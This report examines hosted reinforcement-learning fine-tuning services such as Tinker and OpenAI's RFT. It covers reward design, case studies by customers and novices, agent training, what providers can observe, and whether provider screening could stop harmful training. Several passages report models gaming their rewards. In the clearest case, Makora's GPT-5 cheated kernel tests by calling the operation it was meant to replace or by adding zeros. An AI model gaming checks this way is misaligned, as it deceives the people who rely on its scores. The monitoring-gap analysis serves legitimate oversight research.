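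He then added a reward for spreading boxes across the page. His final model scored about twice as high as GPT-4.1 mini, apparently on the same reward functions. But one of its drawings that got full marks has three unconnected boxes, including one for the specifically requested failover path, so the comparison does not show that his model draws better diagrams.

The services' charts might not show this problem, because OpenAI's validation reward came from the same grader as the training reward. Copernicus would do better to set aside 200 security questions and have its experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The comparison should include a standard model with a good prompt. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a small improvement may be due to chance.

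No hosted service can fully define success for the customer, because the provider does not know which answers the customer would accept. Defining it is easy when a program can check the whole task, as with arithmetic, because the reward and the test can use the same rule. For diagrams, explanations or customer support, it may be harder than running the training.

### What providers say about their users

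In its documentation, Thinking Machines Lab describes Tinker as a tool for researchers and developers, not a "magic black box". The lab's *Reinforcement Learning* lists three groups who might use reward training: people who want a specialist model, researchers who study ways of combining training methods, and researchers who study the algorithms themselves.

In its October 2026 anniversary post, under the heading "Making training accessible", Thinking Machines Lab describes publishing methods and examples for everyone to use. But it also says that its first users were AI researchers with post-training experience who wanted to avoid managing GPUs. They already had the skills that the service leaves to the customer, so their success is weak evidence of what a newcomer could do. The company reports that its users later became more varied, and that demand from large companies has since shifted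 its attention to speed, security and running finished models.

In an interview summarised by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, John Schulman, a co-founder of the company behind Tinker, said more explicitly that the service was aimed at practitioners who understood the algorithms. The company provided code for common methods but expected users to read and perhaps change it. Schulman also planned simpler tools for people who could describe a business problem but had no deep knowledge of machine learning.

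The two descriptions are compatible if "accessible" means that a competent programmer no longer needs a cluster and an infrastructure team. The company's account of its first users supports that claim, but not the stronger claim that someone without experience training models can reliably produce a better one.

### What beginners and students have trained

A blogger called ypyl, who had never fine-tuned a language model, received a $150 credit and followed Thinking Machines Lab's tutorial on translating English into Pig Latin. The tutorial uses supervised training, in which the model learns by imitating examples rather than from a reward. The blogger copied the code and then tried to understand it, with questions about the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, the weights that exclude the prompt from training, and why the target sequence is one token ahead of the input. The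 blogger does not report testing the finished model.

*How I Trained an Email Triage SLM Using Tinker APIs* (Shetty, 2026) describes a project by someone with more preparation. Shetty was a web developer who had spent a year building agents and had taken Google's introductory machine-learning course. He also used imitation, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort emails, assign a priority and draft a reply. He took 400 examples from a public collection and produced the desired outputs with fixed rules, such as assigning high priority to every verification code.

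Shetty reports no serious obstacle but stresses that small details of the data matter a lot. For instance, if the examples lack an end marker, the model does not learn when to stop. He shows that the trained model follows his format, which the original did not, but he does not report its accuracy on unseen emails. He may therefore have taught it the format without making it much better at sorting.

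Raja is the only one of these three who trained by reward. He had already experimented with Prime Intellect's open software, but he was new to running a whole project. He got a run started without much trouble but spent most of his time on faults in the reward.

All three trained a model without operating a GPU, which is good evidence that a programmer can learn to use such a service. But these accounts are self-selected, since people who give up are less likely to write about it. All three could also already program, and Raja had free access and quick help from the company's staff. The accounts are more useful for showing where beginners struggle than for estimating how many succeed.

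Universities give a larger group of newcomers a chance to try. Thinking Machines Lab offers $250 in credits per student, enough for about four runs like the $61 example in the previous section. Early recipients included a Stanford class that compares ways of training personalised models and a Carnegie Mellon class on reinforcement learning. The Carnegie Mellon students could use reward training in their projects. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* says that students in the university's language-processing course will use Tinker for their final projects.

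A lesson for a graduate course at the University of Virginia shows what such teaching can involve. Students need to know roughly how language models work, and during the lesson they only read the code. The example trains a small Llama model on seven Pig Latin translations, and the loss is expected to fall from about 8.2 to 0.8 in six steps. The instructors point out that the model can memorise seven examples, and that its translations of a new phrase vary from one attempt to the next. In the next exercise, students write their own script to train a model to turn questions into database queries, using 5,000 examples. In both tasks the model learns by imitating examples, so students do not have to design a reward.

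These courses show that instructors consider Tinker suitable for computing students, but not how a person would manage without a teacher, a prepared dataset and a background in the subject.

Ready-made recipes and coding agents provide some of this help. Thinking Machines Lab offers tutorials from basic to advanced, and its *Your First RL Run* starts reward training with a single command. It uses the same base model and mathematics problems as *Tutorial 04*, but reaches about 63% accuracy after 15 steps of about a minute each, so a well-chosen recipe can make a great difference. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning LLMs with GRPO*, a two-hour course made with the training company Predibase, teaches reward design and ways to counter reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Research* instructs coding agents to choose models, tune settings and analyse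 training logs, and Nous Research's *RL Training* describes an agent that runs the whole process on Tinker through its own tools. Raja's experience suggests that this help is useful but limited. Codex wrote most of his code, stopped bad runs early and proposed a faster model, but it missed the stacked boxes. These aids can replace a good deal of programming and some knowledge of settings, but the user still needs to notice when a high score is wrong.

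### How to measure the difference a service makes

There appears to be no published controlled comparison of novices who train models with and without a hosted service. The accounts above cannot show how much a hosted service helps, because nobody knows how the same people would have done with rented GPUs and open software. Coding agents make this harder to judge, since they can also help a novice set up a cluster.

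A study of training services could measure the gap between novices and specialists using the design from *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). In that study, five groups of novices, four of which received different kinds of guidance, wrote replies to students' mistakes. The researchers then compared how far each group's replies fell short of those written by experts.

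Researchers could recruit people who know Python but have never trained a language model, and randomly assign them to rented GPUs with open software, a loop-based service or a grader-based service. All would get the same base model, data, budget and deadline. Half of each group would also get a coding agent, to show how much of the benefit comes from the agent rather than the service. Specialists would do the same work for comparison.

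Each participant would attempt two tasks, one with a reliable grader supplied by the researchers and one that required participants to write their own. The researchers would use a hidden test to count how many participants produced a model that beat the well-prompted original model. They would also record the hours and money spent, and why projects failed. If users of hosted services did much better only on the task with a supplied grader, the services would have removed the infrastructure problem but left reward design as the main obstacle.

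If 30% of people succeeded with rented GPUs and 60% with a hosted service, the study would need only about 40 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need considerably more people to measure whether coding agents help one group more than another.

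## What have customers trained, and can they turn a released model into an agent?

The fullest public account of a model trained on Tinker is Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, which Thinking Machines Lab published as a guest post in March 2026. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, used Tinker to train the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to predict events in politics, business and technology.

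### Mantic's forecasting model

Mantic's system works in two phases. Research agents first look for relevant news and summarise it. A second model then reads the summary and describes when the event might happen, as a weighted mixture of scenarios, which the system uses to calculate the probability that it happens by a given date. Mantic trained only the second model, on about 10,000 questions. Mantic ran the research phase for every question before training, so the model learned to make forecasts from a fixed text but did not learn to do research.

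The reward was the Brier score. If p is the forecast and y the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the version in which higher is better is

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

This formula rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which is highest when p = q. Mantic also had little trouble defining success, because actual events determine the answers to the questions. The eight forecasts for the same question almost always differ slightly, so their rewards differ too, and the model can learn something from nearly every group.

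Mantic tested the model on unseen questions from a tournament held by the forecasting platform Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025. On its scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0 and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best standard model in the comparison. The probability the model typically gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%.

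In a second run, without the research summaries and scenario tools, training raised the model's score by only 3 points. It never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them, so the research and tools alone added more than 3 points to the untrained model's score. With them, training added about 7 points, more than twice as much as without them.

Mantic ran the test itself, and the company that sells Tinker published it. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so some concern events after the test tournament. The research summaries for those questions could have contained news that gave away answers to the test questions.

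Thinking Machines Lab's *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for the same kind of task, avoids this problem. It trains on prediction markets that closed before 20 October 2025 and tests on markets first observed on or after that date. A run goes through 1,024 questions twice and produces 32 forecasts per question each time, or about 65,500 forecasts. The model reads news supplied with the question and has no tools.

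| Forecaster | Average Brier reward before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.750 | – |
| Always the average rate in the training data | 0.771 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 | 0.829 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.795 | 0.848 |

The untrained models did only a little better than a forecast that always gives the average rate. Training roughly doubled Qwen's lead over that baseline and tripled GLM's. The exact gains are uncertain because the test has only 256 questions, some about the same event, and Qwen's reward fell to 0.807 late in the run before recovering. But both models improved on questions from after the training period, which makes Mantic's result more believable. Anyone with a Tinker account can repeat the run.

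### GPU programs from a trained GPT-5

Makora, a company that automates GPU programming, trained GPT-5 to write kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*). OpenAI does not release GPT-5's weights, so Makora must have trained the model through OpenAI's own service, where GPT-5 training was in private beta.

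A kernel that failed to compile or gave wrong results earned 0. A correct one earned

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8))

where s is its speed relative to code from TorchInductor, an automatic compiler. A correct kernel at half the compiler's speed earned 0.43, one at the same speed 0.55, and one at twice the speed 0.77. Turning a broken kernel into a slow working one therefore paid more than making a working one four times as fast.

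Makora built training sets of 100 and 1,000 problems and removed those that closely resembled the test problems. After training, the share of correct kernels on 264 test problems, with one attempt each, rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat the compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%.

Training probably accounts for most of the gain, since the comparison is with GPT-5 without this training on the same problems. Tehrani and colleagues call the test problems their validation set. If they used it to choose the best checkpoint, the final score is slightly too high, but this could hardly explain a gain of 33 percentage points. Makora's full agent solved 97.4% of the problems, but it also searches through many candidate kernels and builds on the best ones, so this figure does not measure the effect of training alone. Outside groups could not easily check these results because they would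 need access to the private beta.

The model also sometimes cheated by calling the standard operation it was supposed to replace, or by writing a kernel that only added zeros to the result. Makora counted six such tricks and blocked them with a program that checks whether the code uses the new kernel, followed by a GPT-5 judge.

Makora tried the same training on open-weight Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but their rewards soon stopped rising. Makora says this was because the models could write working kernels for only a few problems. A customer who can download and retrain a model may still be unable to teach it a task too far beyond its existing abilities.

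### Customer figures without a starting point

When OpenAI opened its service in May 2025, it published results from early customers, which VentureBeat reported.

| Company | Task | Reported result | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance AI | Tax analysis | Accuracy up 39% | Accuracy before and after |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians | The untrained model's score |
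| Harvey | Extracting citations from legal documents | F1 up 20%, level with GPT-4o | F1 before and after |
| Runloop | Writing code for Stripe's payment service | 12% improvement | What the company measured |
| Milo | Scheduling | 25 points better on complex cases | Scores before and after |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 from 86% to 90% | Whether 86% was untrained o4-mini or an older system |

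These are the companies' own claims, presented without independent verification. OpenAI has retired the models, so nobody can test them again. The claims still show which tasks customers chose, and all six are fairly narrow.

A newer Tinker example has a similar gap. The investment firm Bridgewater trained Qwen3-235B to pick out financial documents that matter to its investors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes this task as surprisingly hard for language models. The lab reports that the trained model reached 84.66% accuracy on unseen documents, against 78.2% for GPT-5.5, at about a fourteenth of the cost. That comparison may be enough for Bridgewater to choose a model, but it doesn't measure how much training improved Qwen3-235B. Tinker also supports supervised training, so any improvement did not necessarily come from rewards.

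### What agent training needs

In nearly all these projects, the model reads a prompt and produces one answer. Makora is a partial exception. Tehrani and colleagues describe training episodes in which the model can test a kernel and revise it, but they say tool use during training is still in progress.

Agent training needs an environment that responds to the agent during the rollout. Each rollout also needs its own copy of whatever the agent can change. Cognition, for example, used separate virtual machines.

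Long tasks are hard to learn because the reward often arrives only at the end. Suppose an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and any mistake fails the task. It completes about 11% of 10-step tasks, and a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success about 60% of the time. With 20 steps, it succeeds in only about 1% of attempts, so about nine groups in ten contain no success and teach the model nothing. A customer can start with shorter tasks or give partial credit, though Alshehri's bonus for opening the right articles shows how partial credit can go wrong.

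Long rollouts also leave the trainer idle. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers five training runs on Tinker, including one for software engineering and one for tool use. In these runs, a new group of rollouts could start on weights a few versions old, up to a fixed limit. The CISPO loss corrected for the difference and capped each token's probability ratio at 4.

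Finally, only the tokens the model wrote should carry a training signal, as in OpenTinker. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that improves small models automatically, likewise gives weight only to the assistant's tokens in supervised training on Tinker.

A loop-based service can support all of this, because the customer's script can run any environment between two calls to `sample`. A grader-based service can do it only if the provider connects an environment to its loop, as OpenAI did for selected customers and as Amazon's SageMaker AI and Prime Intellect do.

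### A search agent, step by step

Thinking Machines Lab's *Replicating Search-R1 with Tinker* shows how to train a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It replicates Search-R1, a 2025 research project. The default model is Qwen3.5-4B with extended reasoning switched off.

A model needs two searches to find where a film's director was born, because it must learn the director's name before it can look up the birthplace.

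1. The script sends the question and instructions for the search tool to `sample`, and the model writes a request to search for the film.
2. The script runs the search on its own copy of Wikipedia and adds the passages it finds to the record.
3. The script calls `sample` again with the longer record. The model finds the director's name in the passages and asks for a search on that person.
4. The script adds the new passages, and the model writes its answer.
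5. The script compares the answer with the reference and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.

Suppose two of eight rollouts end with the right answer, so that each of the two has an advantage of +0.75, as in the support-ticket example. With assumed lengths, the script would send one of them to `forward_backward` like this:

| Part of the record | Written by | Tokens | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
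| Instructions and question | Customer | 200 | 0 |
| First search request | Model | 40 | +0.75 |
| Passages about the film | Search tool | 600 | 0 |
| Second search request | Model | 40 | +0.75 |
| Passages about the director | Search tool | 600 | 0 |
| Final answer | Model | 20 | +0.75 |

Only 100 of the 1,500 tokens affect the weights. If the customer forgot the zeros, most of the update would train the model to reproduce Wikipedia.

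In a check of 30 training steps, Thinking Machines Lab saw the average reward rise from 0.39 to 0.60. The score rose from 0.27 to 0.47 on Natural Questions, which mostly need one search, and from 0.47 to 0.70 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles. The average reward was about midway between the two scores at both the start and the end, so these scores probably come from the training questions rather than a separate test. An older 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 52% on HotpotQA after a full run, which also suggests that the 0.70 is not from a separate test.

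Qwen3.5-4B already used about three turns per question before training, so it did not have to learn to search. It must have improved in some other way, such as writing better queries, using the passages better, or simply giving shorter answers that match the reference. Weaker models do have to learn to search, and the company says they learn within 10 to 25 training steps.

The company also trained the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare its results with those of the original project. The model scored 49.7% on HotpotQA, against 38.6% in the Search-R1 paper, and also scored higher on the other three question sets. These results show that the method works outside the original team, but not that Tinker trains better, because the two projects used different training losses and search software.

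Starting the run takes one command, but the customer also has to operate the search engine. Thinking Machines Lab provides a ready-made index of Wikipedia, which needs more than 160 gigabytes of memory to work well. The company does not say how many people built the example, though its staff are specialists. A customer with other tools would write new functions for them and adjust the model's instructions.

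### What search agents learn from the reward

A higher score does not prove that an agent has learned when to search. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), a researcher's account of retraining Search-R1 many times, compared how often agents searched on questions that need one fact and on questions that need several. All eight agents with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.6 to 0.9 more searches on the questions that need several facts. Five of the eight smaller agents searched about once on either kind.

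The researcher then broke the search tool. When it returned random documents, which led to wrong answers, the models stopped searching within about 150 steps. When it returned nothing, one model went from about 1.1 searches per question to 3.2. Pointless searches did not lower the reward, so training did not discourage them. A customer who pays for each search would have to include that cost in the reward.

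Most of the runs eventually collapsed, often after peaking in the first 50 to 200 steps. In one, the model's reasoning had turned into a jumble of scripts and code fragments, but some of its answers were still correct and earned the full reward. Checkpoints help only if someone reads the rollouts as well as the score.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked whether training lets an agent solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a reward for correct answers. Then they gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt, and counted a question as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded.

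On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the untrained model solved 77 and the trained one 81. The trained model gained five questions that the untrained one had missed and lost one that it had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training expands what an agent can do, but the numbers are small. On 100 mathematics problems, where neither model could search, the trained model gained three and lost three, so a few results can change by chance. Some of the questions it gained may have been very hard for the untrained model rather than impossible, since a question that a model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. With one attempt per question, which is what a user normally gets, the two models did about equally well.

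The comparison with supervised training is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the 100. The reward-trained model solved nine questions that this copy missed, and the copy solved one that the reward-trained model missed. For this kind of task, reward training seems to have taught the model more than supervised training did.

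### Does the service or the base model supply the agency?

Hosted services arguably make it routine to train an open-weight model to act as an agent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* has ready-made recipes for search, programming with code execution, and multi-agent interaction. The five Nemotron runs used one recipe with a few settings changed, and none needed a supervised stage first.

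Other projects show that the training method can add a great deal of skill, whether or not a provider hosts it. *oss agentic rl reproduction*, a log of attempts to repeat published agent-training projects, reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal raised its success rate on new tasks from about 15.5% to 51%. The run used four GPUs and SkyRL, the open system that can also run Tinker scripts.

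Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to control simulated robots by writing short programs. They used 45 task instances and rewarded the model only for success. On 655 unseen instances, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, higher than that of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training. The programs could call ready-made functions for seeing, moving and grasping, so the model did not learn robotics from scratch. It had the same functions before training, so they do not explain the gain.

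The opposing view is that developers now train open-weight models as agents before releasing them, so customers mostly add a speciality. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes training the company's own open-weight model to work inside various agent programs, with varied tools so that it would not depend on a particular set. In a demonstration before any customer had trained the model, the company asked Inkling to make itself stop using the letter "e", and it wrote a fine-tuning job, ran it on Tinker and tested the result. According to SiliconANGLE, Kimi K2 could already make up to 300 tool calls in one task when Tinker added it.

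Further training may also add little to a model that is already competent. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a null result for agents that carry out simple tasks on web pages. The study tried 18 combinations of settings and starting points on Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, comparing each with a model trained only by imitation.

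Much of the disagreement disappears if "agency" is split into the habit of working in steps with tools and the ability to succeed in a particular environment. In the cases above, Qwen3.5-4B searched several times per question without any training by the customer, which supports the second view, but it failed at four out of five robot tasks until Si and colleagues trained it. Current models usually have the habit when they are released, but they may still need training to succeed in an unfamiliar environment.

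None of these projects started with a model that its developer had deliberately kept from learning to use tools, which is the case that matters most for a rule against releasing agents. The nearest evidence comes from older models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in 2024, which could already complete some terminal tasks before training. A model with no such successes to reinforce would probably need to learn from examples first. Tinker also supports this supervised training, and Thinking Machines Lab reports that it raised the same Qwen model's accuracy in using tools from 42.9% to 63.2%. A newer method, in which expert examples guide the model as it learns from its own answers, raised it to 70.6%. A customer could begin with examples and continue with rewards on the same service.

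How routine this is also depends on who does it. Si and colleagues are a team of 15 from two universities, NVIDIA and a research company. Thinking Machines Lab built both Tinker and its search example. Alshehri, working alone, also trained a search agent on Tinker, but it did worse than a simple program that needed no training.

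## What can a provider see, and what does it check?

Hosted training runs on the provider's machines, so the provider has a chance to notice harmful uses. Whether it does depends on which data it receives, what the contract allows its staff to read, and what its staff or software actually review. A provider may store a prompt and be allowed to read it without ever doing so.

### What reaches the provider

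| Information | Grader-based service (OpenAI, Microsoft) | Loop-based service (Tinker) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Account details; OpenAI also verified organisations | Account details, device and IP address |
| Prompts | The whole data file, including reference answers | The prompts, as tokens; reference answers can stay with the customer |
| Sampled answers | All | All that the provider generates or trains on |
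| Reward code | All, unless the customer may grade on an outside server | None |
| Reward values | Every score | Usually only the advantages calculated from them |
| Tool results | None in OpenAI's public service, which ran no tools; in Agent RFT, whatever the customer's servers returned | Whatever the customer's script adds to the model's context |
| Trained weights | All checkpoints, which the customer cannot download | All saved checkpoints, which the customer can download |
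| Later use | Every request to the model | Only requests to a model that runs on Tinker |

On Tinker, the customer's script sends prompts as lists of token numbers, as sample code from Thinking Machines Lab shows. The provider can turn these numbers back into text almost instantly, so it can still read the prompts.

Thinking Machines Lab tells customers that their data and training loop stay under their control. The reward code does stay on the customer's computer, but the provider can learn a lot about the reward without seeing it. In the support-ticket example, the script would send eight answers to the same ticket, two with an advantage of +0.75 and six with −0.25. If the provider guesses that every reward was 1 or 0, it can infer that the two answers with +0.75 were correct and earned 1, while the other six earned 0. For Copernicus's security questions, the advantages would show which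 answers the company preferred and by how much, but not the average reward.

A custom loss hides the reward better, because the customer's computer sends only how the loss changes with each token's log-probability. But the provider needs numbers like these to compute an update, and can see from them which tokens training makes more likely. With the tokens and these numbers for thousands of answers, someone could probably describe what behaviour the training reinforces, even without knowing why.

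The provider also receives most of what an agent's tools return. In the Wikipedia search example, it receives all 1,500 tokens of the rollout, including the 1,200 from the search tool, because the model has to read the search results before it can continue. The provider cannot see events outside the conversation. If a support agent requests a refund and the tool returns "done", the provider sees both messages but cannot tell whether the money left a real account or a simulated one.

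All of this is linked to an account. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions*, every checkpoint belongs to a training run, every run to a session, and every session to a project within the customer's organisation. The company could therefore look at an organisation's runs together or test a saved model. Once the customer downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere, the company can no longer see how the model is used. OpenAI, by contrast, could see every later request to a trained model.

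### What Tinker's contract allows

The main contract for Tinker is Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026). A large customer can negotiate an enterprise agreement, which overrides these terms where the two conflict, so the rules below may not apply to everyone.

The contract defines customer content to include the customer's inputs, the models' outputs, and any uploaded datasets. Thinking Machines Lab reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor this content, by software or by hand, to check that the customer is following the agreement and the law, and for other "trust and safety purposes". It may also remove content as it sees fit. An employee may therefore read a customer's prompts and rollouts, but the contract doesn't require anyone to.

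People could not realistically read every answer a training run produces. The $61 run described earlier produces 51,200 answers averaging 1,000 tokens each. At three minutes per answer, one person would need about 2,560 hours to read them. Any thorough review has to rely on software, with people reading a small sample.

Another clause lets the company use the content only to provide the service and comply with the law, and keep it only as long as those purposes require. This may conflict with the company's right to monitor for trust and safety, which could cover more than those two purposes. Read together, the terms most likely allow staff to inspect content for abuse but not to reuse it to build products. A customer with valuable data might want the company to confirm this in writing.

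The company faces fewer restrictions on usage data, meaning diagnostic and technical information about how a customer uses the service. It owns this data and may use it for any lawful purpose, including monitoring. The number of requests, their timing and the choice of model would presumably count as usage data. If so, the company can look for unusual patterns across all its customers without reading any content.

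### Prohibited uses

Thinking Machines Lab allows only lawful uses of Tinker. Customers may not use it for fraud, to promote hatred or violence, to develop products that compete with the company's own, or in any way that the company considers harmful or objectionable. The list has no specific rule about weapons or against training a model to act as an agent, and the company publishes recipes for agent training.

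The standard contract bars customers from uploading health, financial or other sensitive data that the law protects, so a hospital could not train on patient records under it. This rule keeps some of the most private material off the platform, but the company can find violations only by inspecting the data or acting on a complaint.

Other developers' models come with their own terms. For example, a customer who trains a Qwen model must follow the terms set by its developer, Alibaba, as well as Tinker's rules while using the service. Thinking Machines Lab is not a party to Alibaba's terms and accepts no responsibility for them. If the customer later breaks those terms on its own computers, it would be up to Alibaba to enforce them.

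Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July, is a separate and much more detailed policy for the company's own models. The company released Inkling the same day, and anyone can download its full weights from Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The policy applies to the weights and any modified version, wherever someone uses them, so it also binds people who train Inkling on their own GPUs, where the company cannot observe them.

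This policy does prohibit users from helping anyone create biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. It also prohibits helping anyone attack critical infrastructure or write malicious code. Users may not remove the model's built-in protective measures in order to do something the policy forbids.

Thinking Machines Lab again has no general rule against agents, but it bars Inkling agents from making automated decisions that affect a person's rights, for instance in insurance, housing or employment. A customer could train an agent to gather the documents for an insurance claim, but not to reject the claim on its own.

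When someone trains Inkling on Tinker, both the model policy and the service contract apply. The model policy prevails if they conflict, but what counts as a conflict is not always clear. For example, the model policy forbids processing sensitive personal information without authorisation, while the service contract forbids uploading it at all. A hospital with its patients' permission might argue that the model policy's more lenient rule applies. The company could answer that the rules don't conflict, because the hospital can obey both by not uploading the data.

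### Suspension

Thinking Machines Lab can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer has broken the use policy, might be committing fraud, or poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the problem is solved, but any charges during the suspension still apply. Either side can also end the contract at any time, for any reason, by giving written notice.

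A customer who leaves normally has 30 days to download its data and models, but one whose contract the company ends for a breach has no such right and may lose every checkpoint still on the platform. The company cannot recall a checkpoint the customer has already downloaded. OpenAI, by contrast, could cut off a customer's trained model completely, because it never released the weights.

### Who can open an account

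During Tinker's private beta, developers and research groups had to request access, according to InfoQ (2025). Thinking Machines Lab could therefore choose its first customers and ask what they planned to train before admitting them. It lost that opportunity when the waiting list ended in December 2025.

New users must give accurate information and may not hide their identity or sell their access keys. Thinking Machines Lab's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the personal information the company collects, including names, email addresses, device identifiers, IP addresses and approximate locations. The company uses this information partly to prevent fraud and misuse, and may pass it to the authorities. These details can help investigators trace a customer, but an email address and an IP address do not prove who someone is. Neither the notice nor the service contract mentions identity documents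 for ordinary customers.

Researchers who want free credits face closer checks than paying customers. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), they can receive up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, enough for about 800 of the $61 runs. They have to submit a research proposal, a tax form, and any other documents the company requests to confirm that they are eligible. The standard contract does not require a customer who pays for the same amount of training to explain what it is for.

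OpenAI was stricter about identity and admitted only verified organisations to its reinforcement fine-tuning service. Verification makes it harder for a suspended customer to return under another name, but it does not reveal what an organisation intends to train.

The companies also exclude countries in different ways. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists permitted places, which do not include China. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used from places not on the list.

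Thinking Machines Lab's contract has customers confirm that they are not in a country under comprehensive trade sanctions, that they are not on a government's list of restricted parties, and that no party on such a list owns half or more of them. The contract names no countries, but the United States has comprehensive sanctions against only a few, such as Iran and North Korea, so this rule would probably not exclude an ordinary Chinese company. Thinking Machines Lab may still disable features by location, but the contract does not specify where.

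### What the providers say they check

OpenAI describes the most extensive checks. It screened the training and test files automatically when customers started a job, not when they uploaded the files. Once a file had passed, the customer could use it again without waiting. OpenAI said the screening was for product safety, but does not explain in its guide what the software looked for.

After training, OpenAI tested the model in 13 categories:

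- hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment
- sexual content and sexual content involving minors
- violence
- intent to self-harm and instructions for it
- instructions for illicit acts
- advice and propaganda that violate OpenAI's policies
- sensitive and highly sensitive data

Each category had its own threshold for failed answers. If a model exceeded any of them, OpenAI blocked its deployment and told the customer which categories were responsible. The customer could then add corrective training data and try again. OpenAI also screened the version it saved when a customer paused a job, so customers could not avoid the test by pausing early.

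All 13 categories concern what a model writes, so a model that answers politely but takes harmful actions with its tools might pass, unless its answers also reveal the harmful behavior. This gap mattered most for Agent RFT.

Microsoft receives the data, the Python code and the instructions for any judge model, just as OpenAI did, except that the code for an outside grader, a feature in private preview, can stay on a remote server. Microsoft does not describe a safety check on the data or the finished model in its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, though it may do so in its general documentation on fine-tuning.

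The clearest sign of automated screening on Tinker is in an appendix to the contract, where Thinking Machines Lab lists OpenAI's Moderation API among the outside services that may process customers' personal data. The API classifies text by categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. Its listing suggests that Thinking Machines Lab sends at least some customer text to OpenAI for classification. But the company does not specify in the contract whether this includes training data or only requests to finished models, or what happens when text is flagged. It also does not mention a safety test that a model must pass before the customer can download it.

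Thinking Machines Lab lists Tinker's audit log among the tools for a customer's own administrators, along with single sign-on and control over which employees can see which project. OpenAI has a similar log, available to customers that enable it, which records administrative events such as changes to users. A bank could use such a log to find out which employee changed an account, but the log's existence does not show that the provider reviews what the bank trains.

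Thinking Machines Lab also monitors its own security logs for possible incidents. The logs help it detect intruders, but the company does not present them as a way to find harmful training.

These contracts, policies and guides show what the companies are allowed to do and some of what they say they do. None of them gives the number of files, models or accounts that a provider has blocked, or how often a check leads to a refusal.

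### The case for privacy

Many customers would prefer a provider that looks at as little of their data as possible. Thinking Machines Lab reports strong interest from security-sensitive industries, and has added encryption, private network connections and detailed access controls to meet their requirements. These features mainly protect customers from outsiders and their own staff. The company encrypts data in storage and in transit, but its machines normally have to decrypt the tokens to train on them.

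Customers have good reason to worry, because training data can reveal more than ordinary requests to a model. Prompts with advantages attached record thousands of judgements about what makes a good answer. The data that the investment firm Bridgewater used to train its document selector would show what its investors consider important. If the provider's staff can read such data, a dishonest employee can steal it. The provider may also be a competitor. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, develops its own models.

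The company addresses this last concern by promising not to train on customers' content or share it to help others develop their technology. It also agrees to keep customers' confidential datasets secret during the contract and for five years afterwards. The terms are very different for people who use the company's own models for free through other companies' platforms. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), those users' content is not confidential and the company may train on it.

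The right to monitor content is almost identical in the two contracts. Tinker's customers are therefore paying for limits on what the company does with their content, not for a guarantee that nobody will look at it. If the company uses OpenAI's Moderation API on training data, OpenAI also receives some of that content.

Providers can reduce the intrusion by having software scan everything and showing employees only what it flags. Employees would still see some innocent customers' material. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, the run with 51,200 answers would produce about 51 false alarms, and an employee would spend around two and a half hours reading a customer's private material to dismiss them. A higher threshold for flagging would protect more privacy but miss more harmful answers.

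Customers who object to any inspection can use SkyRL to run their Tinker scripts on their own GPUs and send nothing to a training provider. A hosted training provider therefore has a commercial reason to inspect less, or at least to tell customers little about its inspections.

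## Could providers stop harmful training?

The right to inspect a training run does not by itself let a provider stop a harmful one. Hosted services would work as a monitoring chokepoint only if four things were true:

1. Most training of the kind that matters passes through a few providers.
2. Those providers can tell harmful runs from harmless ones.
3. They can act before the trained weights leave their machines.
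4. A customer they refuse has no easy substitute.

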